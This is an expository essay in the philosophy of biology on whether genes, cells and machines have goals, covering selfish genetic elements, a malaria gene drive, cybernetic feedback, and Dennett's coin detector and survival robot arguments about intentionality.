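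A biologist could make the same prediction without imagining any strategists, by calculating how many copies of each gene survive under different patterns of growth. Veit reports that the evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner, who defends talk of agents, agrees that it can always be translated this way in principle. The derivation of *pq*(2*k* − 1) is a small example, since it uses only frequencies. Haig argues that people are much better at working out what rivals will do than at following long chains of cause and effect, so imagining rivals helps them find the right calculation.

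In "The Strategic Gene" (2012), Haig describes such a strategist as a set of copies of a gene rather than a single molecule. Some of the copies have an effect, and some leave more copies because of it. In the case of SR, the set would include the copy in a male's developing sperm cells and the copies in his daughters. The set is a useful unit for working out what selection will favour, but no part of it plans anything.

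Ågren also defends this way of thinking in *Looking at genes through a human lens*. He considers it most useful for things that are totally different from us. A biologist who talks about what a chimpanzee wants can easily confuse its state of mind with its evolutionary advantage. This confusion is less likely with genes, because they have no states of mind.

### Okasha's unity of purpose

Under Okasha's test, an organism can usefully be treated as an agent when its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, such as leaving offspring. Okasha calls this unity of purpose. A biologist has to assume it to go from the function of one trait, such as a meerkat's warning call, to what the whole meerkat wants.

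He takes the idea from human agency, where it has two parts. A person's goals should fit together reasonably well, and their actions should tend to further those goals. Everyone falls short of this sometimes, but if someone's goals always conflicted and their actions served none of them, nobody could say what that person was trying to do.

Male flies with SR fail the test in one respect. Most of their traits, including courtship, evolved because they helped flies reproduce, but the failure to make Y-bearing sperm evolved because it helped SR. A biologist who assumed that every trait served the fly's reproduction would look for some benefit in having no sons and wouldn't find one.

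Okasha's second example is an ant infected by a liver fluke, a parasitic worm. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a grazing sheep may swallow it. The climbing serves the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle, but the ant still forages for its own benefit.

He also imagines a gene that makes a mother mouse kill any of her pups that lack it. Such a gene could spread, but biologists could not explain the killing by anything the mouse was trying to achieve, because it leaves her with fewer surviving offspring.

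These failures are partial, and Okasha thinks most organisms pass the test most of the time because they have evolved ways to suppress conflict among their parts. These include fair segregation, programmed cell death, and inheriting mitochondria (the parts of a cell that release energy from food) from only one parent. *Adaptation and the Parliament of Genes* uses mathematical models and simulations to show why suppression may be common. Selection on a selfish element favours greater distortion of inheritance, but greater distortion also strengthens selection for genes that suppress the element. *Paris* fits this account, but SR so far does not.

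SR might have a single purpose even if the fly doesn't. A short gene seems to pass the test easily because it has no parts that could be inherited separately and work against one another, but SR carries three inversions (flipped stretches of chromosome) that hold over 2,100 genes. When Fuller and colleagues separated the inversions, two of them together produced only weak distortion, and the third alone produced none. The strong effect requires genes from different parts of the chromosome.

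The genes within SR are inherited together because inversions mostly prevent the exchange of DNA with an ordinary X. But exchange sometimes occurs between two of the three inversions, and over time it would separate them. Fuller and colleagues modelled this and concluded that only strong, continuing selection can explain why the three inversions almost always occur together. SR's unity therefore depends on circumstances, much as an organism's does.

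SR also harms females with two copies of it, which slows its spread. This doesn't give SR a second, conflicting purpose, because selection did not favour it for harming females. The harm probably comes from damaging mutations that have built up in the inversions. On sperm production, therefore, SR passes Okasha's test better than the fly does.

Passing the test doesn't make SR an agent. According to Veit, Okasha also expects something like flexible behaviour from anything described as an agent, but SR does the same thing in every male. It doesn't represent future copies or how to produce them, so it meets none of the criteria for intention. "SR wants more copies" means only that SR's effect on sperm spread by getting SR into more offspring.

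### Warnings about agential thinking

Veit defines agential thinking as modelling something as making a choice to achieve a goal. Godfrey-Smith, in a 2009 book on natural selection, called agential thinking a trap. He granted that it can be useful, but thought that people who start thinking about little agents with agendas find it hard to stop. He borrowed the term "Darwinian paranoia" for the habit of seeing a plot behind every evolutionary outcome.

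Psychologists have found that people easily attribute intentions to things that have none. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a short film of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a box. Viewers readily described what the shapes were trying to do.

Godfrey-Smith also thought that agential thinking distorts evolutionary theory. An agent with a long-term goal has to last long enough to reach it, at least in the form of copies. Biologists who think in terms of agents may therefore conclude that evolution requires long-lasting replicators, when it only requires offspring to resemble their parents to some extent.

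Dennett replied in 2011 that he had expected many embarrassing examples in the book and found none. He wasn't troubled by its mixture of literal and metaphorical talk, because he sees no sharp line between real agents and things that merely behave like them.

Veit tries to supply the missing examples. In one, bacteria grow in a beaker of broth, and some mutants produce a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Other cells, which biologists call cheats, then arise and live in the mat without making glue. As they multiply, the mat collapses. In 2010 Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that the cheats could also act like seeds, leaving the mat and founding new ones. Later experiments found that groups whose life cycle included the cheats became fitter than groups that had to get rid of them. Veit thinks the word "cheat" had made this idea harder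 to see.

The example is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the word "cheat" held anybody back. Rainey and Kerr used it in the title of the paper that proposed the new idea. Veit himself admits that the mistake may have been calling these particular cells cheats, rather than thinking in terms of agents.

SR shows more clearly what agential thinking can and can't do. Asking who benefits from the missing sons quickly leads a biologist to the X chromosome. From that answer, one would expect SR to spread through the whole population, but it stops at about 30 per cent. To explain why, biologists had to count the offspring of females with two copies and find out how often females mate.

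### A gene drive for malaria mosquitoes

Geneticists have also built genes that distort their own inheritance. A team at Imperial College London designed a gene drive to reduce the numbers of *Anopheles gambiae*, one of the main mosquitoes that spread malaria in Africa. Only the females bite. The drive contains genes for Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, and for a short guide RNA that directs Cas9 to a particular site. The researchers inserted the drive at that site, inside the gene *doublesex*, which females need to develop normally.

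In a mosquito with one copy, the drive copies itself into the partner chromosome like this:

1. In the cells that give rise to eggs or sperm, the guide RNA leads Cas9 to the intact *doublesex* gene on the partner chromosome.
2. Cas9 cuts the gene there.
3. The cell's repair enzymes mend the break, using the chromosome that carries the drive as a template.
4. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, so nearly all the eggs or sperm do too.

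If the drive is copied onto nine out of ten partner chromosomes, *k*, the share of eggs or sperm that carry it, is 0.95. Half would have carried it anyway, and nine-tenths of the other half gain it. Females with one copy can still reproduce, but those with two are sterile and can't bite. Males remain fertile and pass the drive on.

Kyros Kyrou and his colleagues reported the results in 2018. They set up two cages of 600 mosquitoes each, with the drive initially in one-eighth of the copies of the gene. Every mosquito carried the drive by the seventh generation in one cage and the eleventh in the other, and both populations then collapsed. In 2021 the group reported that the drive had also wiped out populations in much larger cages within a year.

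An earlier drive from the same laboratory had failed because of resistance. Sometimes a cell rejoins the cut ends and a few letters of DNA change in the process, so Cas9 may no longer recognise the site. If the gene still works, females that inherit the altered version stay fertile, and it spreads. Over 25 generations in a cage, the earlier drive became more common and then declined as such versions replaced it. Price and colleagues note that resistance to drives of this kind can appear in as little as one generation. The laboratory chose the site in *doublesex* because it hardly varies among *Anopheles* mosquitoes, which suggests that most changes there would ruin the gene. It found no resistance spreading in the 2018 cages, but rare mutations have many more chances to arise in a wild population, which is vastly larger.

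By the start of 2026, nobody had released a gene drive into wild mosquitoes. In August 2025, the government of Burkina Faso ordered Target Malaria, the research consortium developing the *doublesex* drive, to stop its work there. The consortium had just released modified males that carried no drive. Later that year, researchers in Tanzania reported tests of mosquitoes modified to hinder the malaria parasite, using parasites from infected local children. Those mosquitoes lacked the Cas9 gene, so the modification couldn't spread as a gene drive on its own.

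The researchers intend to reduce the number of mosquitoes and, ultimately, malaria. When resistance stopped one drive from working, they chose a different target, as people do when a plan fails. The drive has the design-based purpose of reducing the population, but it does not represent that outcome, and it would keep spreading even if a perfect malaria vaccine made it unnecessary. The repair enzymes have the selected-effects function of mending broken chromosomes, and they copy the drive only because it is on the template.

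After a few generations in a cage, the drive has a selected-effects function of its own. Most of its copies exist because earlier copies were inserted into partner chromosomes, so copying is now the mechanism's function on this account, as well as the designers' purpose. Making females sterile is still only the designers' purpose, because it never helped the drive spread. A mutant drive that still copied itself but left females fertile would spread faster, but the designers would consider it a failure.

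## The thermostat and the homing torpedo

A gene drive keeps spreading whether or not the number of mosquitoes falls. Some much simpler machines do respond to the effects of their actions. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20°C on a cold evening. When the air around its sensor cools to 19.5°C, the thermostat switches the heating on. The radiators warm the room, and at 20.5°C the thermostat switches the heating off. The room then cools to 19.5°C, and the cycle starts again. If someone opens a window, the heating stays on for longer.

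Engineers call this negative feedback. The distance between a system's present state and some other state affects what the system does in a way that reduces that distance. In the 1940s a group of scientists argued that negative feedback explains what it is to pursue a goal, without referring to minds or natural selection. If they were right, copying DNA might literally have a goal.

### Purpose defined by behaviour

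Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed studying animals and machines in the same way, by examining their inputs and outputs and ignoring what is inside. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The paper helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

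The three authors called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A machine can serve a purpose without behaving purposefully in this sense. People design clocks to tell the time, but the hands don't move towards a final position. A gun works just as well when somebody fires it at random. However, the authors considered a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism purposeful in itself.

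The paper doesn't explain how such a torpedo works. A simple kind has a microphone on each side of its nose, and a run might go like this:

1. A ship lies ahead and to the right, so its propellers sound louder in the right-hand microphone.
2. The difference between the two signals turns the rudder to the right.
3. As the nose swings towards the ship, the signals become more equal and the rudder straightens.
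4. The ship turns left, the left-hand signal becomes the louder one, and the rudder moves left.
5. The corrections continue until the torpedo hits the ship or runs out of power.

Feedback can also go wrong. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that follows a moving light and turns too far. The light is now far to the other side, so the machine turns back even harder, and its swings grow until it misses the light. They saw the same thing in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

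They reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. This avoids the old worry that a goal would have to act backwards in time, since the torpedo's rudder responds to the present sound of the ship, not the future explosion. They were less clear about whether every purpose needs feedback. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it, but they also classed as purposeful a frog's strike at a fly, which is too fast for the frog to correct by sight.

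They admitted that the phrase "may be interpreted" was vague. A determined observer could interpret a river as directed to the sea.

### Nagel's conditions

Ernest Nagel, the philosopher who criticised Mayr's idea of a genetic program, wanted a definition of goal-directedness that didn't depend on the observer. According to Okasha, the definition Nagel defended in 1977 began with two conditions. A goal-directed system has *plasticity*, meaning it can reach the end state from different starting points and by different paths. It also has *persistence*, meaning changes inside the system make up for disturbances from outside. The water content of the blood meets both conditions, because the kidneys adjust how much water they let out.

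A marble in a bowl also seems to meet these conditions. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns there after a nudge. Nagel did not think that marbles have goals, so he added a condition called *orthogonality*, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the disturbance and the correction must be independent, so that the laws of physics would allow one without the other. If a thermostat breaks, a room can be cold while the heating stays off. Some people have a hormone disorder in which the kidneys keep passing large amounts of water even when the body is short of it. But a marble halfway up the side of a bowl must have a force pulling it down, because gravity and the slope fix that force.

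The condition separates thermostats from marbles by picking out systems with a correcting mechanism that can break, but it isn't obvious that having such a mechanism is the same as having a goal.

### How a cell restarts stalled copying

Copying DNA often involves corrections of this sort. The two old strands separate and the new ones grow at a replication fork, which stalls when, for example, polymerase reaches a damaged base that it can't read. A cell has several ways of getting past the damage. A specialised polymerase may take over for a short distance and copy across the damaged base, often inaccurately. Or copying may start again further along, leaving a gap for repair enzymes to fill.

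Sometimes the helicase that separates the strands falls off as well. In *E. coli*, a protein called PriA can then bind to the fork and help to load a new helicase, and another protein, PriC, can start the reloading by a different route. In 2000 the geneticist Steven Sandler reported that the bacteria survive the loss of either protein but not of both. Human cells prepare many more starting points for copying than they normally use, so if a fork stalls for good, copying can begin at a spare one and reach the unfinished stretch from the other side.

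DNA copying meets Nagel's conditions for being goal-directed. The cell can complete a copy by different routes and despite damage. The correction is also independent of the disturbance, since a fork can stall and stay stalled in a bacterium without PriA and PriC. The goal belongs to the cell's whole copying system rather than to polymerase, which cannot restart an abandoned fork by itself.

Copying could have a goal in this sense without anything intending it. A driver who finds the road closed takes another road because she knows it leads to the same town, but PriA binds to an abandoned fork because of its shape. In a test tube, PriA and its partner proteins load a helicase onto a short synthetic fork, even though there is no chromosome to finish copying. As far as biologists know, nothing in the cell represents the finished copy or the routes to it, so the restart system fails the tests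 for outcome and means.

### Several goals for the same behaviour

During the Second World War, Allied ships towed noisy devices behind them to draw German acoustic torpedoes away. If a torpedo heads for one of these decoys, we could say that its goal is to hit the ship and that it has made a mistake. We could also say that its goal is to reach the loudest noise, or to keep the signals in its two microphones equal, and that it is doing well. Without a decoy, all three descriptions fit what the torpedo does.

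Experiments can rule out some descriptions of a system's goal. If someone puts a hot lamp beside a thermostat, the heating goes off while the rest of the room gets cold, so the thermostat must be keeping the temperature of its own sensor steady. But other descriptions always remain. Cells sometimes complete a copy in a way that makes it less accurate, which suggests that the goal of the restart system is a complete copy rather than a perfect one. That behaviour also fits the goal of dividing, or of having no abandoned forks. Okasha considers this the basic problem for behavioural definitions, because what a process does doesn't determine which goal, if any, it has.

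James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne make a similar point in *Biological agency*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*. Animals reach death from many starting points and despite many interruptions, yet no biologist thinks death is their goal.

A behaviour's function is what it evolved to do, which can differ from its goal, so a biologist can't always find the goal by asking why the behaviour evolved. Wright's plankton, for example, follow the light but probably gain safety from predators. Wright thought that a function could also differ from a goal by being a later effect of reaching it. Okasha disagrees, because if reaching the goal led to something that helped the animals survive, then reaching the goal helped them survive too, and a biologist could equally well call reaching the goal the function. He thinks function and goal differ only when the goal and the benefit merely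 tend to occur together, as dim light and safety do.

By this reasoning, the goal and the function of restarting a fork are probably the same. Selection favoured the restart proteins because they led to complete copies of the DNA, which allow a cell to divide.

Behavioural definitions also have trouble with goals that don't exist, like the salmon's dried-up stream. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler discussed a cat that crouches by a mousehole with no mouse in it. Rosenblueth and his colleagues held that a goal guides behaviour through signals from it, but an absent mouse sends no signals. Their defenders can correctly reply that the cat *would* pounce if a mouse appeared. But it would presumably pounce on a toy as well, so what it would do fits several goals too.

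### A representation of the goal

Biologists have a better explanation of the salmon. In the 1970s Arthur Hasler and his colleagues exposed young coho salmon to one of two artificial chemicals and released them into Lake Michigan. When the fish were ready to breed, the researchers scented one stream with each chemical. Most of the fish they recovered from the streams were in the one scented with the chemical the fish had been exposed to when young, although the fish had never been there before. Salmon evidently remember a smell and follow it, so a salmon can look for a stream that no longer exists.

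This fits Okasha's proposal that a goal-directed system must contain a representation of its end state. In one simple version, the system compares that representation with its actual state and changes that state to match.

If a goal must be represented before it is reached, fewer things have goals. A thermostat may qualify, since its setting specifies 20°C before the room reaches that temperature. The simple torpedo doesn't, because it stores no target and only compares the signals from its two microphones. Yet Rosenblueth and his colleagues used torpedoes as their model of a purposeful machine. DNA copying doesn't qualify either, unless some state of the cell turns out to represent the complete copy.

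The thermostat still doesn't intend to warm the room. Even if its setting represents a temperature, and that may depend on the people who marked the dial, nothing in the thermostat represents heating as a way to reach that temperature. If an electrician connected it to an air conditioner instead of a boiler, it would switch on the cooling whenever the room was too cold, and keep it on as the room got colder.

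### Purposes that people project onto nature

Okasha's alternative, that people project goals onto nature, rests partly on how varied the supposed examples are. A tadpole turns into a frog, a salamander regrows a leg, and a salmon finds its stream. Philosophers have treated all of these as goal-directed, but a biologist who learns how one of them works learns nothing about the others. Perhaps all they have in common is that they remind people of somebody trying to do something.

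People make this mistake with lifeless things. Varella (2018), in *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology*, gives the example of the "sailing" stones of Death Valley. Light winds move the stones when thin sheets of ice melt around them, but they leave long, nearly straight tracks in the dry mud, as if they had chosen the shortest route.

In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), the psychologists Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston tested whether scientific training removes the tendency. They asked physical scientists from leading American universities to judge whether explanations were true or false. Some were unwarranted explanations by purpose, such as that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe, and others were controls. Some of the scientists could take as long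 as they liked, while others had about three seconds for each explanation. Undergraduates did the same task, as did members of the public of the same age as the scientists.

Scientists who had to hurry accepted more false purpose explanations than those who did not. The hurried scientists remained accurate on the control items, so they weren't just guessing. Scientists accepted fewer false purpose explanations overall than the other two groups, but a second study found no difference between scientists and humanities scholars. Long education therefore seems to make people less likely to accept these explanations, with no further effect from a career in physical science.

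*Means to an end*, a later study of moral judgement, also found that people accepted more misconceptions about purpose under time pressure. Schachner, Kelemen and colleagues later found a bias towards explanations by function among people in China, which counts against the idea that the bias comes from Western religions.

Even so, people don't see purpose everywhere. *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education* describes a study in which seven- and eight-year-olds chose between two explanations of why something is green. Most preferred to say that plants are green because it helps there to be more plants, while most preferred to say that emeralds are green because they consist of tiny green parts. Young children already have and use good reason to treat living things differently from stones.

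Kelemen and her colleagues used false purpose explanations, so their results can't show that all such explanations are false. They do give us a reason to distrust a quick impression that something has a goal. But the thermostat's feedback, the salmon's memory and the second route for restarting a fork would all exist even if nobody were watching, though people may project the idea that these things belong together.

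### The dispute over agency in cells

Some biologists go in the opposite direction and treat cells and tissues as agents. The best-known advocate is Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, who made the case with Dennett in "Cognition All the Way Down", a 2020 essay in *Aeon*. They argued that biologists can predict and control cells better by asking what the cells detect, what they remember and what end state they are working towards. They did not claim that cells are conscious or understand what they are doing.

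Levin's experiments are the strongest part of the case. In 2012 his group reported on tadpoles with eyes, jaws and other parts of the face in the wrong places. As the tadpoles grew into frogs, many of the misplaced parts moved along unusual paths to roughly normal positions. In 2017 the group reported an experiment on flatworms, which can regrow a whole body from a piece. The researchers cut up worms and soaked the pieces for a few days in a chemical that interferes with electrical signals between cells. About a quarter of the pieces grew into worms with a head at each end. Most of the others looked normal, but when the researchers cut these again in plain water, about a quarter of the new pieces grew two heads. The normal-looking worms had an altered pattern of voltages across their bodies, although the treatment had not changed their DNA.

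Levin interprets the voltage pattern as a stored target, like the setting of a thermostat. If he is right, medical researchers may one day be able to change the target and let the cells build the organ, without controlling each cell.

DiFrisco and Gawne think that talk of agency adds nothing that biologists can test. They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness: adaptation, which natural selection explains, and the pursuit of goals that an animal represents mentally, which probably requires a complex nervous system. They see no third kind that yeast, ferns and mammals share. Suppose a biologist says that a wound heals because the body is an agent with the goal of healing. No experiment could remove only the agency and check whether the wound still heals, and the statement does not predict when healing will fail. Biologists can, however, block a particular signalling molecule to see whether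 healing depends on it.

They also reject the argument that, because human agency evolved gradually, agency must go back to the simplest organisms. Flight evolved gradually too, but it isn't useful to say that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly a little.

The biologist Sonia Sultan, whom DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, says they misunderstood her. She told Quanta Magazine (*Is Life Just Different?*, 2026) that agency in her sense is a physical result of natural processes and doesn't involve conscious desire or intentionality. She and two colleagues had defined it as a living system's capacity to contribute to its own persistence by regulating itself in response to conditions. Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, agrees that anybody who says mechanisms can't explain agency needs very good evidence, but complains that DiFrisco and Gawne chose too broad a target. Okasha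 told Quanta he worries that in such moderate versions, "agency" often seems to be just a fancier word for an organism's ability to vary its responses.

DiFrisco and Gawne are right about the wound, but they go too far in saying that researchers can identify goals unrelated to survival and reproduction only in creatures that can report their mental states. A rat that stops pressing a lever when it no longer wants the food gives an experimenter good evidence about its goal without reporting anything. DiFrisco and Gawne also ask for a detectable feature, apart from the outcome itself, that would show what the goal is. The flatworm's voltage pattern looks like one, since researchers can measure it before any new head exists. Natural selection is unlikely to have favoured worms with two heads, so past selection alone can't explain why two heads were the target.

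A biologist could still predict the second head from the voltage pattern without ever using the word "agent". Levin can fairly reply that thinking about targets led him to look for the pattern, just as thinking about strategists helped Haig with imprinted genes. If the pattern represents a worm with two heads, the tissue resembles the thermostat. It has a setting, but nobody has found anything in it that represents how to build a head.

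## The coin detector and the survival robot

The numbers on a thermostat's dial are about temperature because people printed them there for other people to read. Philosophers call this kind of aboutness derived intentionality. *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist* (2015) defines it as intentionality that comes at least partly from other intentionality that exists independently. Original intentionality has no such source. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk because English speakers use it that way, but the shopper's wish for milk seems to be about milk even though no one agreed that it should be.

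The American philosopher John Haugeland argued that some intentionality must be original. In a passage that *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009) quotes, he compares derived intentionality to the image in a photocopy. A photocopy may come from another photocopy, but the series has to start with a page that isn't one. Many philosophers think that intentionality starts in the mind.

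In *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett argued that human minds also get their aboutness from a source outside themselves, one that has no mind. He used two machines to make the case, one very simple and the other about as capable as a person.

### A coin detector in Panama

A drinks machine built in the United States contains a device that tests coins. When a customer puts in a quarter, the device goes into a physical state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. The device also goes into state Q for some worthless metal discs, called slugs, and it occasionally rejects a good quarter. If slugs became common, engineers would build a more sensitive device, but they would stop when the improvements cost more than the stolen drinks.

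Now suppose somebody moves the machine to Panama. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters. The designs differ, but the weight, size and metal are the same, so a standard vending machine can't distinguish the two coins. When a customer in Panama puts in a quarter-balboa, the device goes into the same state as before. In the United States that would have been a mistake. In Panama it is correct, and a US quarter is now the slug. (In reality Panamanians use US coins as well, so the example needs an owner who doesn't want them.)

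Nothing inside the device has changed, so nothing inside it determines which coins it accepts by mistake. Dennett imagines adding a counter that reads 1,435,792 after ten years in the United States and keeps counting in Panama. He asks whether this record of earlier service would mean the device is still a quarter detector. That seems unlikely, since the counter goes up by one for either coin.

### What an artifact is for

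According to one account, an artifact's purpose is what its maker intended it to do. This explains why a broken toaster is still for making toast. It also implies that the coin detector will always be for detecting US quarters, even if a Panamanian company bought it for another job. Dennett gives the example of someone who tries to make a pocket watch and produces a hopeless watch that happens to be a superb paperweight. If only the maker's intention counts, the object is still a watch after thirty years of use as a paperweight.

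On another account, a machine's purpose is whatever its user intends it to do. If somebody uses a drinks machine as a doorstop, its purpose is to hold a door open. This account handles changes of use well, but it lets machines acquire purposes very easily. Someone might buy an untested machine at an auction, hoping it accepts quarter-balboas. Detecting quarter-balboas would then be its purpose, even if it could only ever detect dimes.

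Dennett, following Millikan, prefers an account based on selection. The device's purpose is to do whatever somebody chose it for. If the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, it is correct the first time it accepts one. If it arrived in Panama by accident, accepting the first quarter-balboa means nothing. But if somebody then notices that it is useful and keeps it for that reason, it is correct to accept quarter-balboas from then on.

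The accounts give different verdicts on the first quarter-balboa that the machine accepts:

| How the machine came to be in use | Maker's intention | User's intention | Selection for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner tested it with quarter-balboas and then bought it | Mistake | Correct | Correct |
| It arrived by accident and nobody has noticed what it accepts | Mistake | Neither | Neither |
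| The owner bought it untested, hoping it would accept them | Mistake | Correct | Neither, until the owner keeps it because it does |

In everyday life we don't have to choose between these accounts, because a thing can be made for one job and used for another. On all three, whether the detector has accepted something by mistake depends on a standard that comes from people. Someone who believes in original intentionality can accept this.

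Dennett adds that even a complete record of what people intended may be a poor guide, since the franchise-holder could be a fool. We often learn more from what a thing does well. A panda grips bamboo with a "thumb" that evolved from a wrist bone, and a biologist can tell what it is for without deciding whether it is really a thumb.

### Whether people are like coin detectors

Dennett first brought up the coin detector while discussing a draft chapter by Fodor on how mental states can misrepresent things. He thought a vending machine that accepted a slug would be a simple case to start with. Fodor immediately replied that the example was irrelevant, and that the American philosopher John Searle was right that artifacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett thought this reply revealed what they had been disagreeing about for years, because he believed people were just more sophisticated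 coin detectors.

Dennett illustrated the disagreement with a man called Jones, who looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. Suppose somebody takes Jones to another planet that has schmorses instead of horses, which only a trained biologist with special equipment could tell apart. When Jones sees a schmorse there, Fodor and Searle would say there is a fact about whether he wrongly believes it is a horse or rightly believes it is a schmorse, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact, just as there may be none about what the detector's state means when it first arrives in Panama.

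Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, shares much of Dennett's outlook but finds three flaws in the vending machine example:

- The owner's wishes can change what counts as a mistake during the machine's life. Facts about evolution are facts about an animal's origins, so they can't do this for an individual animal.
- The machine is too simple. We can say that it makes no mistakes at all, and nothing follows about animals with more complicated behaviour.
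- The machine has no goal. It does nothing to get coins into itself, and if its goal were to get rid of bottles, every coin it accepted would serve that goal equally well. Bennett thinks that even a thermostat is a better example.

The second flaw is the most serious, and it is why Dennett needed a more complicated machine. A device that responds to one kind of stimulus in one way gives us little evidence about what its state means. We have much more evidence about what Jones believes, because he can ride horses, read about them and ask whether the animal outside is one.

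### The robot that protects a sleeper

Suppose you want to experience life in the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for over four hundred years. You can't rely on your descendants to look after it, because the distant ones may not care about you.

You could install the capsule in a place with plenty of sunlight and water, but then it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a road there. Dennett compares this to the way plants live. The alternative, which resembles the way animals live, is to put the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and avoid danger.

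You will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have built robots for the same purpose, and yours will have to compete with those robots for fuel or form alliances. It will need to monitor its own states, and it will be able to report what it takes them to mean. It will work out smaller goals from its overall goal of keeping you alive, and some of them may take a century to achieve. Some may be bad for you, and another robot might even persuade yours to give up its mission.

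Dennett's opponents say that this robot only behaves *as if* it plans and decides, and that any aboutness in its states comes from its engineers. He argues that they must then say something similar about people:

1. An artifact has only derived intentionality, however sophisticated it is, because its designers built it to serve their ends.
2. Human beings are products of natural selection in the way that the robot is a product of engineering. As Dawkins put it, they are survival machines for their genes.
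3. Human intentionality is therefore derived too.

A person can pursue goals that do nothing for her genes, for instance by using contraception, just as the robot can pursue projects that do nothing for the sleeper. Dennett doesn't think this makes either one's intentionality original. On his view, a shopping list in the head gets its meaning the same way a list on paper does, from its role in a larger scheme of purposes.

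Dennett himself raises the objection that genes don't literally want anything, so if human intentionality derives from theirs, something literal depends on something metaphorical. He answers that natural selection does the designing and the genes only benefit from the design. Natural selection is the source of our intentionality, even though it has no foresight and represents nothing. He regards this as an advantage, because an explanation of minds that started with another mind would leave that mind unexplained.

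In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) wrote that he had been astonished to find philosophers dismissing the claim about survival machines, since the biology behind it was uncontroversial. He was right that natural selection shaped human bodies, including brains. But a philosopher can accept this without accepting the conclusion, because the argument also depends on products of selection being like artifacts in the way that matters for meaning.

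### Searle and intrinsic intentionality

In 1992, Searle distinguished three kinds of statement. "I am thirsty" attributes a real desire to the speaker. "My lawn is thirsty" describes the lawn as if it had one. A French sentence that means "I am very thirsty" has a real meaning, but gets it from French speakers. Searle called the intentionality of the speaker's thirst *intrinsic*. A thirsty woman alone on an island wants water even if nobody ever interprets her behaviour or decides what her thirst is about.

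Searle had argued in 1980 that running a program can't give a computer this kind of intentionality. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to work out which symbols to pass back. His answers could convince them that he speaks Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer that does the same thing doesn't understand Chinese either.

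Some critics replied that a computer inside a robot, with cameras and moving parts, would be different. Searle answered that the man in the room would just receive more symbols. Some would come from a camera, but he wouldn't know where they came from or what they meant. By the same reasoning, a symbol in the survival robot might represent a reservoir to the engineers but not to the robot.

Searle's example shows that a person can follow rules for symbols without understanding the symbols, but it doesn't directly answer Dennett. Searle believed that brains produce intentionality and didn't deny that brains evolved, so he would say that evolution produced an organ with intrinsic intentionality. Dennett would say that the engineers may have done the same, and that Searle has not explained why a product of evolution can have intrinsic intentionality when a product of engineering with the same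 abilities can't.

### Dretske's view of learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske looked for a natural process that could give a state a meaning of its own. He began with a doorbell, which normally rings because somebody has pressed the button. If a short circuit makes it ring, the ringing doesn't indicate a visitor, although it is still supposed to. The bell has this function because of the people who installed it, and Dretske wanted a function that didn't come from anybody's intentions.

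He thought learning could supply it. Suppose an animal repeatedly encounters something that matters to it, such as food, and one of its internal states comes to control its behaviour because that state indicates food. The state's purpose in that animal is then to indicate food. If something else later triggers the state, the animal has made a mistake by a standard that no designer or owner set.

Dretske also applied this to Dennett's robot. He told Dennett that people could build an artifact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start. The coin detector never learns, so all its meanings come from people. If the robot learned in its first years which signs lead to water, it would then have some meanings of its own.

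Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be wrong, but nothing marks the end of the first period. The account also gives no meaning to states that an animal doesn't have to learn. Dretske accepted this consequence because he thought there were no innate beliefs.

Dennett answered with the example of the cuckoo. Soon after hatching, a cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest, before it could have learned that the chicks from those eggs would compete with it for food. This behaviour has a purpose, whether or not the chick understands it. Dennett argued that if learning can give a state a meaning during one animal's life, selection should be able to do the same for an innate state over many generations.

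Fodor's first objection isn't decisive, since a boundary can be vague while the cases on either side are clear. The cuckoo example shows that unlearned behaviour can have a function, but not that the chick has a belief. Bennett thinks either evolution or learning can support explanations by belief and desire. If an animal has run, swum and climbed to get food, we can expect it to dig for food too, either because evolution gave it many ways of getting food or because it can learn new ones.

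If Dretske is right, some artifacts can have original intentionality, so the first step of Dennett's argument is false. A robot and a person would still be alike, but the reason would be that both had meanings of their own.

### Nanay's objections from biology

In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (2006), the philosopher Bence Nanay doubts that natural selection relates to minds as engineers relate to machines. Nanay first asks whether selection can explain why an organism has the traits it has. Sober had argued that it can't. Suppose a female gains a useful new trait by mutation and passes it to her daughter, while the female's brother, who lacks the trait, dies young. The daughter has the trait because of the mutation and inheritance, and her uncle's death makes no difference to that.

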